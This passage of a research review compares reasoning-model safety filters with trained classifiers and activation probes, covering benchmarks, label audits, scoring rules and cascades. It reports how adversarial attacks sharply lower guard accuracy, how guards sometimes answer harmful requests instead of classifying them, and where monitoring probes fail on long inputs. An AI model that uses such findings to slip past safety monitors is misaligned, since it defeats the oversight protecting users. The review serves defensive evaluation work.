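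Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or its variants and 51% of those with four or more of these words. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but doesn't remove this bias. When Yue and Vance made each of seven language models flag only as many comments as the crowd did, all seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

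## When does the reasoning model win?

OpenAI recommends a reasoning model when harms are new or changing, the domain is too nuanced for small classifiers, labelled examples are scarce, or an accurate label with an explanation matters more than speed. It gives no measurements for these four cases. Other groups have at least partly tested the first three. They have also studied verdicts that take several steps to reach and traffic that differs from the training data.

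Many of these tests compare a small classifier with a reasoning model that is also much larger and has more knowledge. If the larger model recognizes that two brands of cleaner react dangerously, that may be because it has learned what they contain, and it could use that knowledge without writing out any reasoning. The best evidence about reasoning itself comes from running a single model with more and less reasoning, or from training the same base model both ways, as Na did.

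### A new policy or few labels

A model that reads the policy can follow a new version immediately, even if it answers without reasoning first. But reasoning step by step lets the model check the text against each clause in turn, which should help most when the policy contradicts what the model learned in training.

Sreedhar and colleagues tested their Llama guards on two sets of policies that the guards had not trained on. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSA covers settings where the usual rules don't apply, such as a game that allows slurs or legal work that involves graphic descriptions.

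| F1 | Standard safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 |
| Trained without reasoning | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Trained with full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Trained with one sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Trained with full reasoning on 500 examples | 82.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

Reasoning added 6.4 points on CoSA but only half a point on DynaGuardrail, whose policies overlap more with the training data. One sentence of reasoning was enough on the standard tests but gave less than a third of the gain on CoSA. The full-reasoning guard's CoSA score had a standard deviation of two points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

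The last row shows how the reasoning guard performs when labels are scarce. Trained on only 500 examples, it scored four points higher on CoSA than the guard trained on the full training set without reasoning. Those 500 examples were labeled under a different policy from the ones in the test, as an operator's existing labels would be just after the operator wrote a new policy.

A larger model can make up for much of a lack of reasoning. On the Alibaba group's rules for an online shop, the larger Qwen3 model beat the smaller one by 32 points when neither used reasoning, but by only 3 when both did.

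Developers can also train a filter to follow policies without reasoning about them. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a policy and a text and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. They wrote several versions of a policy for each of seven kinds of harm, from permissive to strict, and labelled the same texts under each version. Because a text could violate one version and comply with another, the model had to read the policy to get the labels right.

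On policy versions held out of training, CoPE had an F1 of 91 for hate speech and GPT-4o had 87, and the two tied at 88 for self-harm. CoPE's biggest lead was on harassment, 73 to 30, because GPT-4o caught only 17% of the violations.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and two of CoPE's developers work for Zentropi, the company behind CoPE. The test also suited CoPE, because the held-out policies covered the same seven harms as the training policies, and the developers had revised each policy until an automated labeller gave nearly the same labels under two different wordings. Few operators write policies that clear. Paschalides and colleagues found that CoPE usually did worse with the definitions from ordinary hate-speech datasets than with no definition.

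Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, used policies that mostly had little to do with harm. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 examples, each pairing a conversation with a policy of up to 91 rules. The rules are the kind a business might give its chatbot, such as a ban on offering discounts. None of the test rules appear in the training set. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B in several ways and tested the resulting models on DynaBench and on WildGuard's safety test.

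| F1 | WildGuard's test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Trained on safety data, with reasoning | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Trained on DynaBench, labels only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| Trained on DynaBench, with reasoning | 68.0 | 75.4 |

Training on varied policies raised the DynaBench score by more than 40 points, and adding reasoning to that training didn't raise it further. The group's main 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same with reasoning (73.1) as without it (72.5). GuardReasoner 8B, which was trained to reason about a fixed set of harms, scored 51.1 with reasoning off and 22.0 with it on. Its reasoning probably kept returning to whether the conversation was harmful, when the rule was about something else.

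Training a filter on some policies may not help it much with different ones, though. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies to a small guard's training data raised its score by 5.5 points on new examples from the same benchmark but barely raised it on DynaBench. So reasoning helps most with a new policy when the filter hasn't been trained on similar ones.

### Implied harm

A post can imply a hostile conclusion without using any hostile words. A classifier trained on explicit abuse has few cues for detecting such a post. A reasoning model could write out the implied conclusion and classify that instead.

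In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested filters on such posts. They started with 4,745 hostile posts from existing datasets and used a language model to extract each post's conclusion and the group it targeted. They then worked backwards from the conclusion to two statements that would support it: a value that most readers share and a claim about the group. For example, a post might say that people who increase crime harm the community, and that a certain group increases crime in the town. The post leaves the reader to conclude that the group should be expelled.

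Su and colleagues also made two subtler versions of each post. One refers to the group indirectly, and the other includes disclaimers and reads like an ordinary social-media post. All the versions are meant to support the same conclusion, so the researchers counted how many each filter flagged.

| Share flagged (%) | Original posts | Reasonable-sounding | Indirect reference | Ordinary-looking post |
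|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three encoders | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Three safety models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 mini | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Four smaller open models | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| *gpt-oss-20b* | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| *Gemma 3 4B* | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |

(The last two rows are two of the four open models.)

The encoders did worst, as expected, though nobody had trained them on posts like these. But reasoning doesn't explain why the general models did better. The only model that the study labels as a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, flagged about a quarter as many of the subtlest posts as Gemma 3 4B, which is a fifth of its size. GPT-5 mini, which can also reason, flagged the most, at 49.8%. These models differ in too many ways for the results to show that reasoning is harmful. Broader knowledge is a more likely reason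 for the general models' lead over the encoders.

The figures measure only recall, since Su and colleagues didn't test how many harmless posts each filter would flag. Gemma's high scores may therefore partly reflect a low threshold. The labels are also less certain for the subtler posts. When three annotators checked a sample, a majority could infer the hostile conclusion from 85% of the reasonable-sounding posts but only 64% of the ordinary-looking ones. A filter that agreed perfectly with the annotators would flag about 64% of those.

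Su and colleagues then added the missing intermediate conclusion to the prompt, for example that the group harms the community. Qwen3 4B flagged 92.4% of the ordinary-looking posts with this addition, up from 23.0% without it. They infer that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the argument. That may be right, but the added sentence is openly hostile, so a model could flag it without following any argument. A more informative test would have the model write that sentence itself and check whether its verdict changed.

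Specialised methods can also do better than a general model with a prompt. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) compares methods for detecting implicit hate speech and finds that GPT-4 and Llama 3, with only a prompt, do worse than methods that add extra training data, explanations or structured arguments. Since two of those three additions are forms of reasoning, this is mainly evidence against relying on a prompt alone. Reasoning may also help with harm implied by a picture. The reasoning guard did better than Na's one-pass filter on prompts with images, but the cause is unclear.

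### Verdicts that take several steps

Suppose a policy forbids a chatbot from helping to publish information about a named person, with some exceptions and a further requirement if location data is involved. A filter has to work out which rules apply before it can tell whether the chatbot broke any. This is more like long multiplication than the chemicals question is.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tests filters on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The filter has to name every rule the conversation violates. The first policy has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can tighten one, for about 29 rules in all. The third has about 33 rules, written in an invented framework with its own terms, so the model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety policies.

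| Exactly right (%) | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at its low and extra-high reasoning settings, using a looser score that gives some credit for near misses. More reasoning made little difference for independent rules, but it added 5.5 points for rules with exceptions and 14.5 for the invented framework. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the model and its knowledge stayed the same.

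Part of the drop across the columns comes from having more rules to get right. If errors on different rules were independent, getting all 16 rules right 54.0% of the time and all 29 right 35.3% of the time would both correspond to an error rate of just under 4% per rule. The rate for the invented framework would be about 6%. So exceptions may cause GPT-5.5 less trouble than these scores suggest, and an operator who only needs to know whether to block a conversation would see fewer errors than the table shows.

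gpt-oss-safeguard had difficulty organising the policy. It got almost nothing exactly right when given a whole policy with exceptions, but got 42.3% exactly right when given one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions and conditions attached. Someone has to prepare the policy in that form, and the model then has to run about 29 times per conversation.

Reasoning also led to mistakes. When the policy had exceptions, models often applied one that didn't fit because a phrase in the conversation resembled its condition. Clinicians made a similar mistake when they overrode statistical predictions because of exceptions that didn't apply. Even when the rules were independent, GPT-5.5 sometimes counted a statement against the chatbot when the chatbot had only quoted or denied it.

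The benchmark includes no one-pass classifier trained on its rules, so we can't tell from it how much of this reasoning could be replaced by training. But training on other policies wasn't enough for DynaGuard 8B, which did well on DynaBench but got 6.5% of the cases with independent rules exactly right and none of those with exceptions, even when it judged one rule at a time.

An operator may also want to screen the long reasoning that some chatbots write before they answer, because it may contain harmful details even when the chatbot then refuses the request. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on this task. They took 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, had four small models write reasoning and answers, and kept 5,000 complete sets. Three larger models then labelled each part by majority vote.

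| F1 | Prompts | Answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 guards | 75.8 | 70.5 | 66.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 87.0 | 81.4 | 79.6 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.3 |

Most guards did worst at judging the chatbot's reasoning. On this text, gpt-oss-safeguard, which writes out its own reasoning, held up better than WildGuard but stayed behind PolyGuard, which gives no explanations, and YuFeng-XGuard, which can give its verdict before any explanation. It should have overtaken them if writing out reasoning helped guards judge such text. However, Wu and colleagues limited each guard to 1,024 tokens of output, which may have cut some of gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning short. It also missed harm more often than it raised false alarms, so a stricter policy might have narrowed the gap.

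TRACE also tests OpenAI's suggestion that a reasoning model is worth the extra delay when the operator needs explanations. Wu and colleagues compared the words in three guards' explanations with the passages the labelling models had quoted as evidence. On a scale where 100 means identical wording, no guard scored above 15, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored between 10 and 13. The measure is harsh, since a 100-word explanation containing an entire 15-word quotation would score only 26. Even so, the guards did not reliably point to the harmful passage.

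Sometimes a filter fails only because it can't see the whole conversation. *LLaVAShield* (2025) describes a test with 129 harmful conversations that included images. Three existing guards, one limited to images, one to text, and one to a single turn, together flagged 38.8% of the conversations, while a guard trained on whole conversations flagged 89.9%. That guard had also been trained for this particular task, and the test included no harmless conversations, but seeing the whole conversation probably explains much of its advantage. A one-pass filter can also be given the whole conversation, and Kramár and colleagues designed probes specifically for long inputs.

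### Traffic unlike the training data

The patterns a trained classifier has learned become less reliable when new topics appear or when people whose messages get blocked start to write differently. A reasoning model that judges a text against a definition of harm should depend less on how past examples were worded.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The guard with the best overall accuracy classified roughly nine in ten of the public prompts correctly, but only a third of the new ones. The guard with the smallest drop lost about six percentage points, but it had classified only a little over half of the public prompts correctly.

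These drops are hard to compare, because nearly all the new prompts were harmful while well over a third of the public ones were harmless. A guard that rarely flags anything will score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Young's figures imply that this explains the whole drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. But the overall leader caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts, and a smaller share of the harmful new ones. Young suggests that it may have been trained on some of the public prompts, though the new ones may have been harder.

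Hoover and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3 4B comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than Young's test, which didn't compare guards with and without it. They trained two versions of the model only on DynaBench's business rules, then tested both on WildGuard's unfamiliar safety prompts and responses. The version that learned only from labels scored 53.2, and the one that also learned to reason scored 68.0. The two had tied on DynaBench. The reasoning version also had a round of reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the gain. But reasoning similarly helped NVIDIA's Gemma guard on several unfamiliar test sets and not on the familiar one.

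*RSafe* (2025) also reports that a reasoning guard did better than existing guards on WildGuard's test, especially on prompts written to get past filters. The test was outside the reasoning guard's training data. The existing guards were trained differently, so the result is weaker evidence about reasoning. In Na's study of text and images, reasoning guards narrowly beat his one-pass filter on three smaller sets of responses but lost to it on the two largest.

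Reasoning has not made guards robust to attackers who adapt. When Wu and colleagues broke down the TRACE results by type of attack, one type cut YuFeng-XGuard 8B's F1 on the chatbot's reasoning from 84 to 39, and PolyGuard's from 83 to 15. Guards that write text can also answer a harmful request instead of classifying it, which an encoder cannot do. Young found that two of them did this in more than a tenth of their responses.

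A reasoning model's clearer advantage against adaptation is that an operator can change its instructions quickly. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns what the real risks are. Updating a policy to cover a new behaviour requires someone to notice the behaviour and describe it, while retraining a classifier also requires labelled examples.

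## What can benchmark labels and average scores settle?

Nearly every result so far, for both parole boards and safety filters, is an average over many cases. Recht argues that scoring by averages almost guarantees that a statistical rule will win. His argument also shows what a filter must do to win a moderation benchmark, which is not quite the same as enforcing a policy.

### Why the actuary wins almost by definition

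Suppose each case has recorded data x, such as a parolee's age and offence, and an outcome y that is either positive (y = 1) or negative (y = 0). A forecaster who has only x must give the same prediction p to every case with the same x. A scoring rule S(p, y), fixed in advance, sets the penalty for each prediction, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

Take all the cases that share one value of x, and let q be the share that turned out positive. The average penalty for this group is

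q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

This expression depends on the cases only through q, the group's outcome rate. The best prediction is therefore determined by q and the scoring rule, no matter who makes the prediction or how.

The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, sets the penalty at (p − y)². For a group of ten cases, three of them positive, the average penalty is

0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = p² − 0.6p + 0.3 = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

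The squared term is never negative, so the best prediction is the outcome rate, 0.3, which gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.21. An expert who says 0.5 for every case gets a penalty of 0.25. An expert who picks three cases as the positives, giving them 1 and the others 0, can expect a penalty of 0.42 if the picks are no better than chance.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected in 1942 that nobody has a 30% chance of reoffending. In his view, if ten people are each given that chance, three are certain to reoffend and seven are certain not to. Recht's derivation is compatible with this view because the recorded data, x, don't show which three will reoffend. An expert who can tell has information that x leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. Meehl would then check how often such insights are right.

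The scoring rule matters as much as the rate. If it counts correct yes/no answers, the best answer is "no" for all ten cases. In his study of news-site comments, Yadav assumes that leaving up a toxic comment is five times as bad as removing a harmless one. With that weighting, the total penalty is 15 for passing all ten and 7 for removing all ten, so the best answer becomes "yes" for all of them. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines the best decision.

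Real filters show the same effect. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested open models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. OLMo was more accurate (68% against 54%), but at Yadav's costs, Llama's errors would cost less than half as much as OLMo's. If only 1% of the items were harmful, OLMo's errors would cost about a seventh as much as Llama's.

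### Where the argument stops

The derivation describes the best possible forecaster, and an actual formula may fall well short of it. An expert or a reasoning model that also gave 0.3 would score the same as the formula. The derivation also doesn't provide a way to sort cases into groups, which is most of the difficulty with text. Almost every message is unique, so a classifier has to learn from its training data which messages to treat as alike. A reasoning model might group some of them better, for instance by treating two brands of cleaner like the chemicals they contain.

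A formula has to estimate the rates from past cases. If three of ten cases were positive, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so an expert's guess might well be more accurate than the formula's 30%.

The rates also change. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. He adds that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict reliably. This is less of a problem for a safety filter when the change is a new written policy, because a reasoning model can apply the policy at once.

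An average score is a poor guide when one case matters far more than the rest, such as a workable request for help with a biological weapon. In principle, the scoring rule can give that case more weight. If missing such a request is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule flags every group in which more than about one message in 10,000 is harmful. But to show with 95% confidence that a group falls below that rate, an operator would need about 30,000 labelled messages from it, none of them harmful. Nobody has such data for rare and catastrophic requests, so the operator has to rely partly on an expert's understanding of what an answer would make possible.

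Recht also objects that the people a decision affects care more about their own case than about the average. A doctor or judge may consider benefits to a person that the score doesn't include.

### Outcomes and opinions

In a moderation benchmark, y is usually a labeller's opinion rather than an outcome such as a new arrest, so q is the share of similar texts that labellers called harmful. The filter with the best average score best predicts the labellers' judgments, including their mistakes.

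Suppose an operator's policy allows questions about which household chemicals are dangerous together, but annotators marked 80 out of 100 such questions as harmful. A classifier that has learned the annotators' habits flags all 100 and scores 80%. A reasoning model that applies the policy perfectly allows all 100 and scores 20%. If labels and policy differ on a tenth of a benchmark, a model that applies the policy perfectly can't score above 90%, while one that imitates the annotators perfectly could score 100%.

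This advantage depends on the labellers making consistent mistakes. No filter can predict random mistakes, so they lower every filter's score and shrink the measured gaps between filters. If a tenth of the test labels are flipped at random, a true difference of five points in accuracy appears as four.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an extreme example from research on AI agents. The code that generated the data tested whether an attack had "infected" an agent by checking for a fixed roleplay phrase. In several of the datasets, the phrase matches the positive label exactly, so a filter that only searched for the phrase would score perfectly. In another file, only 86 of 1,579 positive examples contain the phrase, so the same filter would catch about 5% of them. The paper proves that a filter can match this kind of flawed label perfectly and still rank the real behaviour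 arbitrarily badly.

### Audits of moderation labels

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) checked whether labels matched policy in 1,785 items sampled from eight existing benchmarks. In its system, one copy of a language model argues that a chatbot's response breaks a written policy, another defends the response, and a third decides. Where the system's decision differed from a benchmark's label, three people reviewed the case, and the researchers changed the label only if all three agreed with the system. They changed 14.7% of the labels in their BeaverTails sample and 14.4% in their ToxicChat sample.

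The paper explains that many of these labels follow from a different definition of harm, although it sometimes calls them noise. For example, ToxicChat includes conversations in which the chatbot's response is empty. These may be labeled toxic because of the user's message, but the question in the audit was whether the response was harmful, and an empty response can't be harmful. Some cases are also hard to decide. BeaverTails' annotators agreed on whether an exchange was safe only about 82% of the time.

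The audit favours CourtGuard, because people reviewed only the labels that CourtGuard disputed. Any mistake it shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The new labels reduced CourtGuard's error count by 92, gpt-oss-safeguard's by 76, and that of WildGuard, which gives its verdict without reasoning, by 70.

Suleymanov and colleagues also tested the filters on 795 responses to attacks designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. Three annotators labelled the responses using the written policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium.

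| F1 | Eight benchmarks, original labels | Eight benchmarks, audited labels | Attack responses, labelled from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 83.4 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 76.8 | 81.8 | 90.0 |
| CourtGuard, two rounds of debate | 84.5 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Changing the labels narrowed WildGuard's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard by only one point. On the set that annotators labelled from the policy, gpt-oss-safeguard led by three points. We would expect this if benchmark labels disadvantage a model that follows a policy, since gpt-oss-safeguard was applying the MLCommons policy in every test. But this set also had different texts, so WildGuard's difficulty with these particular attacks may explain some of the reversal.

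Hu found much less disagreement. He had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six benchmarks without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.89 and 0.87. On a balanced set, this means each model disagreed with the labels on about 6% of items. Hu kept each benchmark's own definition of unsafe, whereas Suleymanov and colleagues applied a common standard to all eight benchmarks they studied. This probably explains much of the difference, and it suggests that most labels are reasonable by their benchmark's definition but may not fit an operator's policy.

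*Protect* (2025), a company's paper on its own guard, reports that many labels in public safety datasets were based on keywords rather than context. This favours a classifier trained on the same kind of labels, because keywords are easy to learn. The company corrected the labels with help from a language model, which introduces the opposite bias.

Benchmark labels produced by a language model favour filters that classify text in a similar way to that model. *PolyGuard* (2025) used GPT-4o to produce the correct answers for two of its test sets. GuardReasoner was trained to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o, so a guard of that kind might do well on such a test partly because its classifications resemble GPT-4o's.

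Those habits can be wrong. Claude Haiku, for example, tends to read "you" as a sign of toxicity. The toxic share of comments falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply in a thread if the crowd's labels are used. With Haiku's labels it rises by 0.93 points, largely because deeper replies address someone more often. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any result from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65. High average agreement can therefore hide errors that fall mainly on one kind of message.

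### Overlap between training and test data

Many benchmarks come with their own training set, made by the same people in the same way. A filter trained on that set learns how they chose their texts and what they labeled unsafe, which gives it an advantage on the benchmark. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports results for guards trained separately on each of three datasets (Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat) and tested on all three, which makes it possible to measure this advantage.

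| Average F1 | Same source as training | Other two sources | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, a lightweight guard without reasoning | 84.6 | 73.0 | 11.6 |
| ARBITER, with written reasoning | 86.2 | 76.4 | 9.9 |
| LR-Guard, with hidden reasoning | 86.9 | 76.3 | 10.5 |

All three guards lost about ten points or more on unfamiliar sources, far more than the differences of a few points found in most tests of reasoning. The guard without reasoning lost the most, but it is also built on a different model, so the lack of reasoning may not be the cause. The results also can't separate the effect of unfamiliar texts from the effect of unfamiliar definitions of harm.

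LeanGuard and GuardReasoner share a training corpus that draws on WildGuard, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which also supply test sets. By the sizes that Liu and colleagues list in *REALGUARD*, those four account for about 59% of the 13,474 test examples. The comparison between the two guards is still fair because both trained on the same data, but the overlap gives both an advantage over a prompted model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. It may also hide a benefit of reasoning if, as NVIDIA's experiments suggest, reasoning helps mainly with unfamiliar texts.

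Test items sometimes get into the training data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that 899 of the 900 items in one public test were in the classifier's training set, along with 765 of the 900 in the test's adversarial version. The developers discovered this only by searching for exact matches, and then ruled the test out. The same search found no overlap with their main benchmark, though it would have missed paraphrases. General language models may also benefit from this problem, because their pretraining data could include public benchmarks.

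### Comments that divide the raters

A benchmark usually turns several opinions into one label. In the news-site comments that Yadav used, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters say so, and according to Yue and Vance, two thirds of the comments in their version have four raters. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. The chance that at least two out of four do so is

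1 − 0.6⁴ − 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.52

So the comment is slightly more likely than not to get the label "toxic", although most people would disagree.

Yadav's decision model gave a probability of 0.96 to the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of its raters called toxic. It gave the same probability to a sarcastic remark about who was to blame for 49 deaths, which 30% of its raters called toxic. The benchmark counts the first verdict as correct and the second as an error. A policy that banned sarcastic attacks on other users might well treat both as violations.

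The decision model's confidence didn't identify which comments were contested. When Yadav used low confidence to pick out the quarter of comments that divided the raters most, the AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. On random traffic, when the model gave a probability of 0.97, only 49% of raters on average called the comment toxic. If each rater's vote counts as an outcome, the best prediction under Recht's formula is 0.49. Predicting 0.97 instead adds (0.97 − 0.49)², or about 0.23, to the Brier score.

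Trained classifiers did better at detecting disagreement among raters. The confidence of a logistic regression fitted to the same comments predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.70. On a smaller, balanced sample, the version of Detoxify trained on these comments reached 0.77, and the version trained on Wikipedia comments reached 0.65. A classifier fitted to a group's ratings seems to learn where the raters are likely to disagree as well as what they usually think. This gives it an advantage on close calls, even when the policy gives no reason to prefer the majority's answer.

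Yadav raised the decision model's AUROC for contested comments from 0.46 to 0.75 by asking it six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring how uncertain its answers were across them. On a hate-speech dataset, the same method reached only 0.52, so it may work only when the questions match what raters disagree about.

Some researchers avoid the problem by removing contested items. Hu's benchmark omits ToxiGen statements that people rated 3 on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the test no longer includes the borderline cases in which reasoning might help most.

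### A fairer test

A fairer test would start with a written policy and traffic that none of the models could have trained on. Several experts who know the policy would label each message independently, without seeing any filter's verdict or explanation. They would then discuss their disagreements and record any remaining split instead of forcing a single answer.

Both kinds of filter would draw on the same policy and labels. The classifier would train on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labels made under this policy, to show how many it needs. The reasoning model would get the policy itself, and the operator could use the same labels to choose its threshold or improve its prompt. Halfway through the test, the operator would change a rule and measure how long each filter took to recover. The operator would also run the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off, to show whether the benefit came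 from the reasoning or only from the policy.

Finding enough harmful messages would take a lot of work. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports that people checked 4,800 conversations that a model had called harmless and an automatic check had not sent for review, and found four toxic ones. Checking unflagged messages is essential for estimating recall, but with a purely random sample, experts spend most of their time reading harmless messages.

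The experts could instead label more of the messages that score high or that the filters disagree on, as long as every message has a known chance of selection. A message with a one in 50 chance then counts as 50 messages in the results. Yue and Vance use this kind of method to estimate trends in toxicity, and prove that the estimates are unbiased whatever mistakes the labelling model makes. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend.

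Tonneau and colleagues' study of Twitter comes closest to this design, since native speakers labelled random tweets under the platform's policy. But the researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels or let their general model reason in writing. Catastrophic requests would need a separate test even under the better design, because random traffic may contain none. Experts would have to write these requests, and the results should list each one that a filter missed, since an average would give every miss equal weight.

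## Does combining the two beat either alone?

An operator can let a trained classifier handle most messages and use a reasoning model only for those where it is most likely to help. The usual method is a cascade, in which the classifier scores every message and sends only some of them to the reasoning model, which requires more compute.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A typical cascade has two thresholds. The first stage allows messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second stage, which makes the final decision. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the chemicals question, which scored 0.62, would go to the second stage.

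The messages that the first stage keeps get the same verdict as they would without a cascade, so accuracy can change only on the deferred ones. Let d be the share of all messages that the first stage defers. Let f be the share of deferred messages on which the second stage fixes an error, and s the share on which it spoils a correct verdict. Then

gain over the first stage = d × (f − s)

Suppose the first stage defers 8% of messages, and the second stage corrects 30% of the first stage's verdicts on them and changes 10% from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.08 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Out of 10,000 messages, the second stage receives 800, corrects 240 errors and adds 80 new ones.

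The second stage can't fix more errors than the first stage made. If the first stage is right about 95% of the deferred messages, f is at most 5%, and a second stage that spoils 10% makes the cascade worse than the first stage alone. The expert in the broken-leg example had this problem. A cascade therefore needs a first stage whose scores show where it is likely to be wrong.

A cascade can also be more accurate than its second stage alone, but only because of the messages that the first stage keeps:

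gain over the second stage = (1 − d) × (share of kept messages that only the first stage gets right − share that only the second stage gets right)

A cascade that fails this second test may still be worth using, because it costs much less than running the second stage on every message. If the first stage costs 1 unit per message and the second costs 100, deferring 8% of messages costs an average of 1 + 0.08 × 100 = 9 units per message instead of 100.

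An operator can estimate f and s by labelling a sample of deferred messages and running both stages on them. With 500 labelled messages, a difference of 20 points would have a margin of error of about five points. An operator who weighs misses and false alarms differently should do the calculation separately for harmful and harmless messages.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The first stage is an activation probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the second is a Gemini model with a detection prompt.

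Most of their work went into the probe, because the existing designs failed on long inputs. They trained nearly all of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, with the harmless long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They compared several ways of turning the scores of individual tokens into one score for the prompt:

- A linear probe averages the scores of all the tokens.
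- An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- A MultiMax probe keeps only the highest score from each of several scoring functions.
- A rolling-window probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest one.

| | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
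| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
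| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The last column combines the results on nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and Google wants to block almost no ordinary users.

As expected, averaging made the linear probe miss nearly every attack in a long prompt. Keeping only the highest scores solved that problem but caused false alarms, since among a million harmless tokens, some are likely to score high by chance. The rolling window avoids both problems fairly well, because a single odd token has less effect on a ten-token average. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and refines programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one reached 2.53% and also relied on the highest scores.

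In Kramár and colleagues' full results, a version of the rolling-window probe has an error of 2.50%, slightly worse than Flash and Pro, although they say elsewhere that it outperforms all the language models. The gap is small given how much less the probe costs to run.

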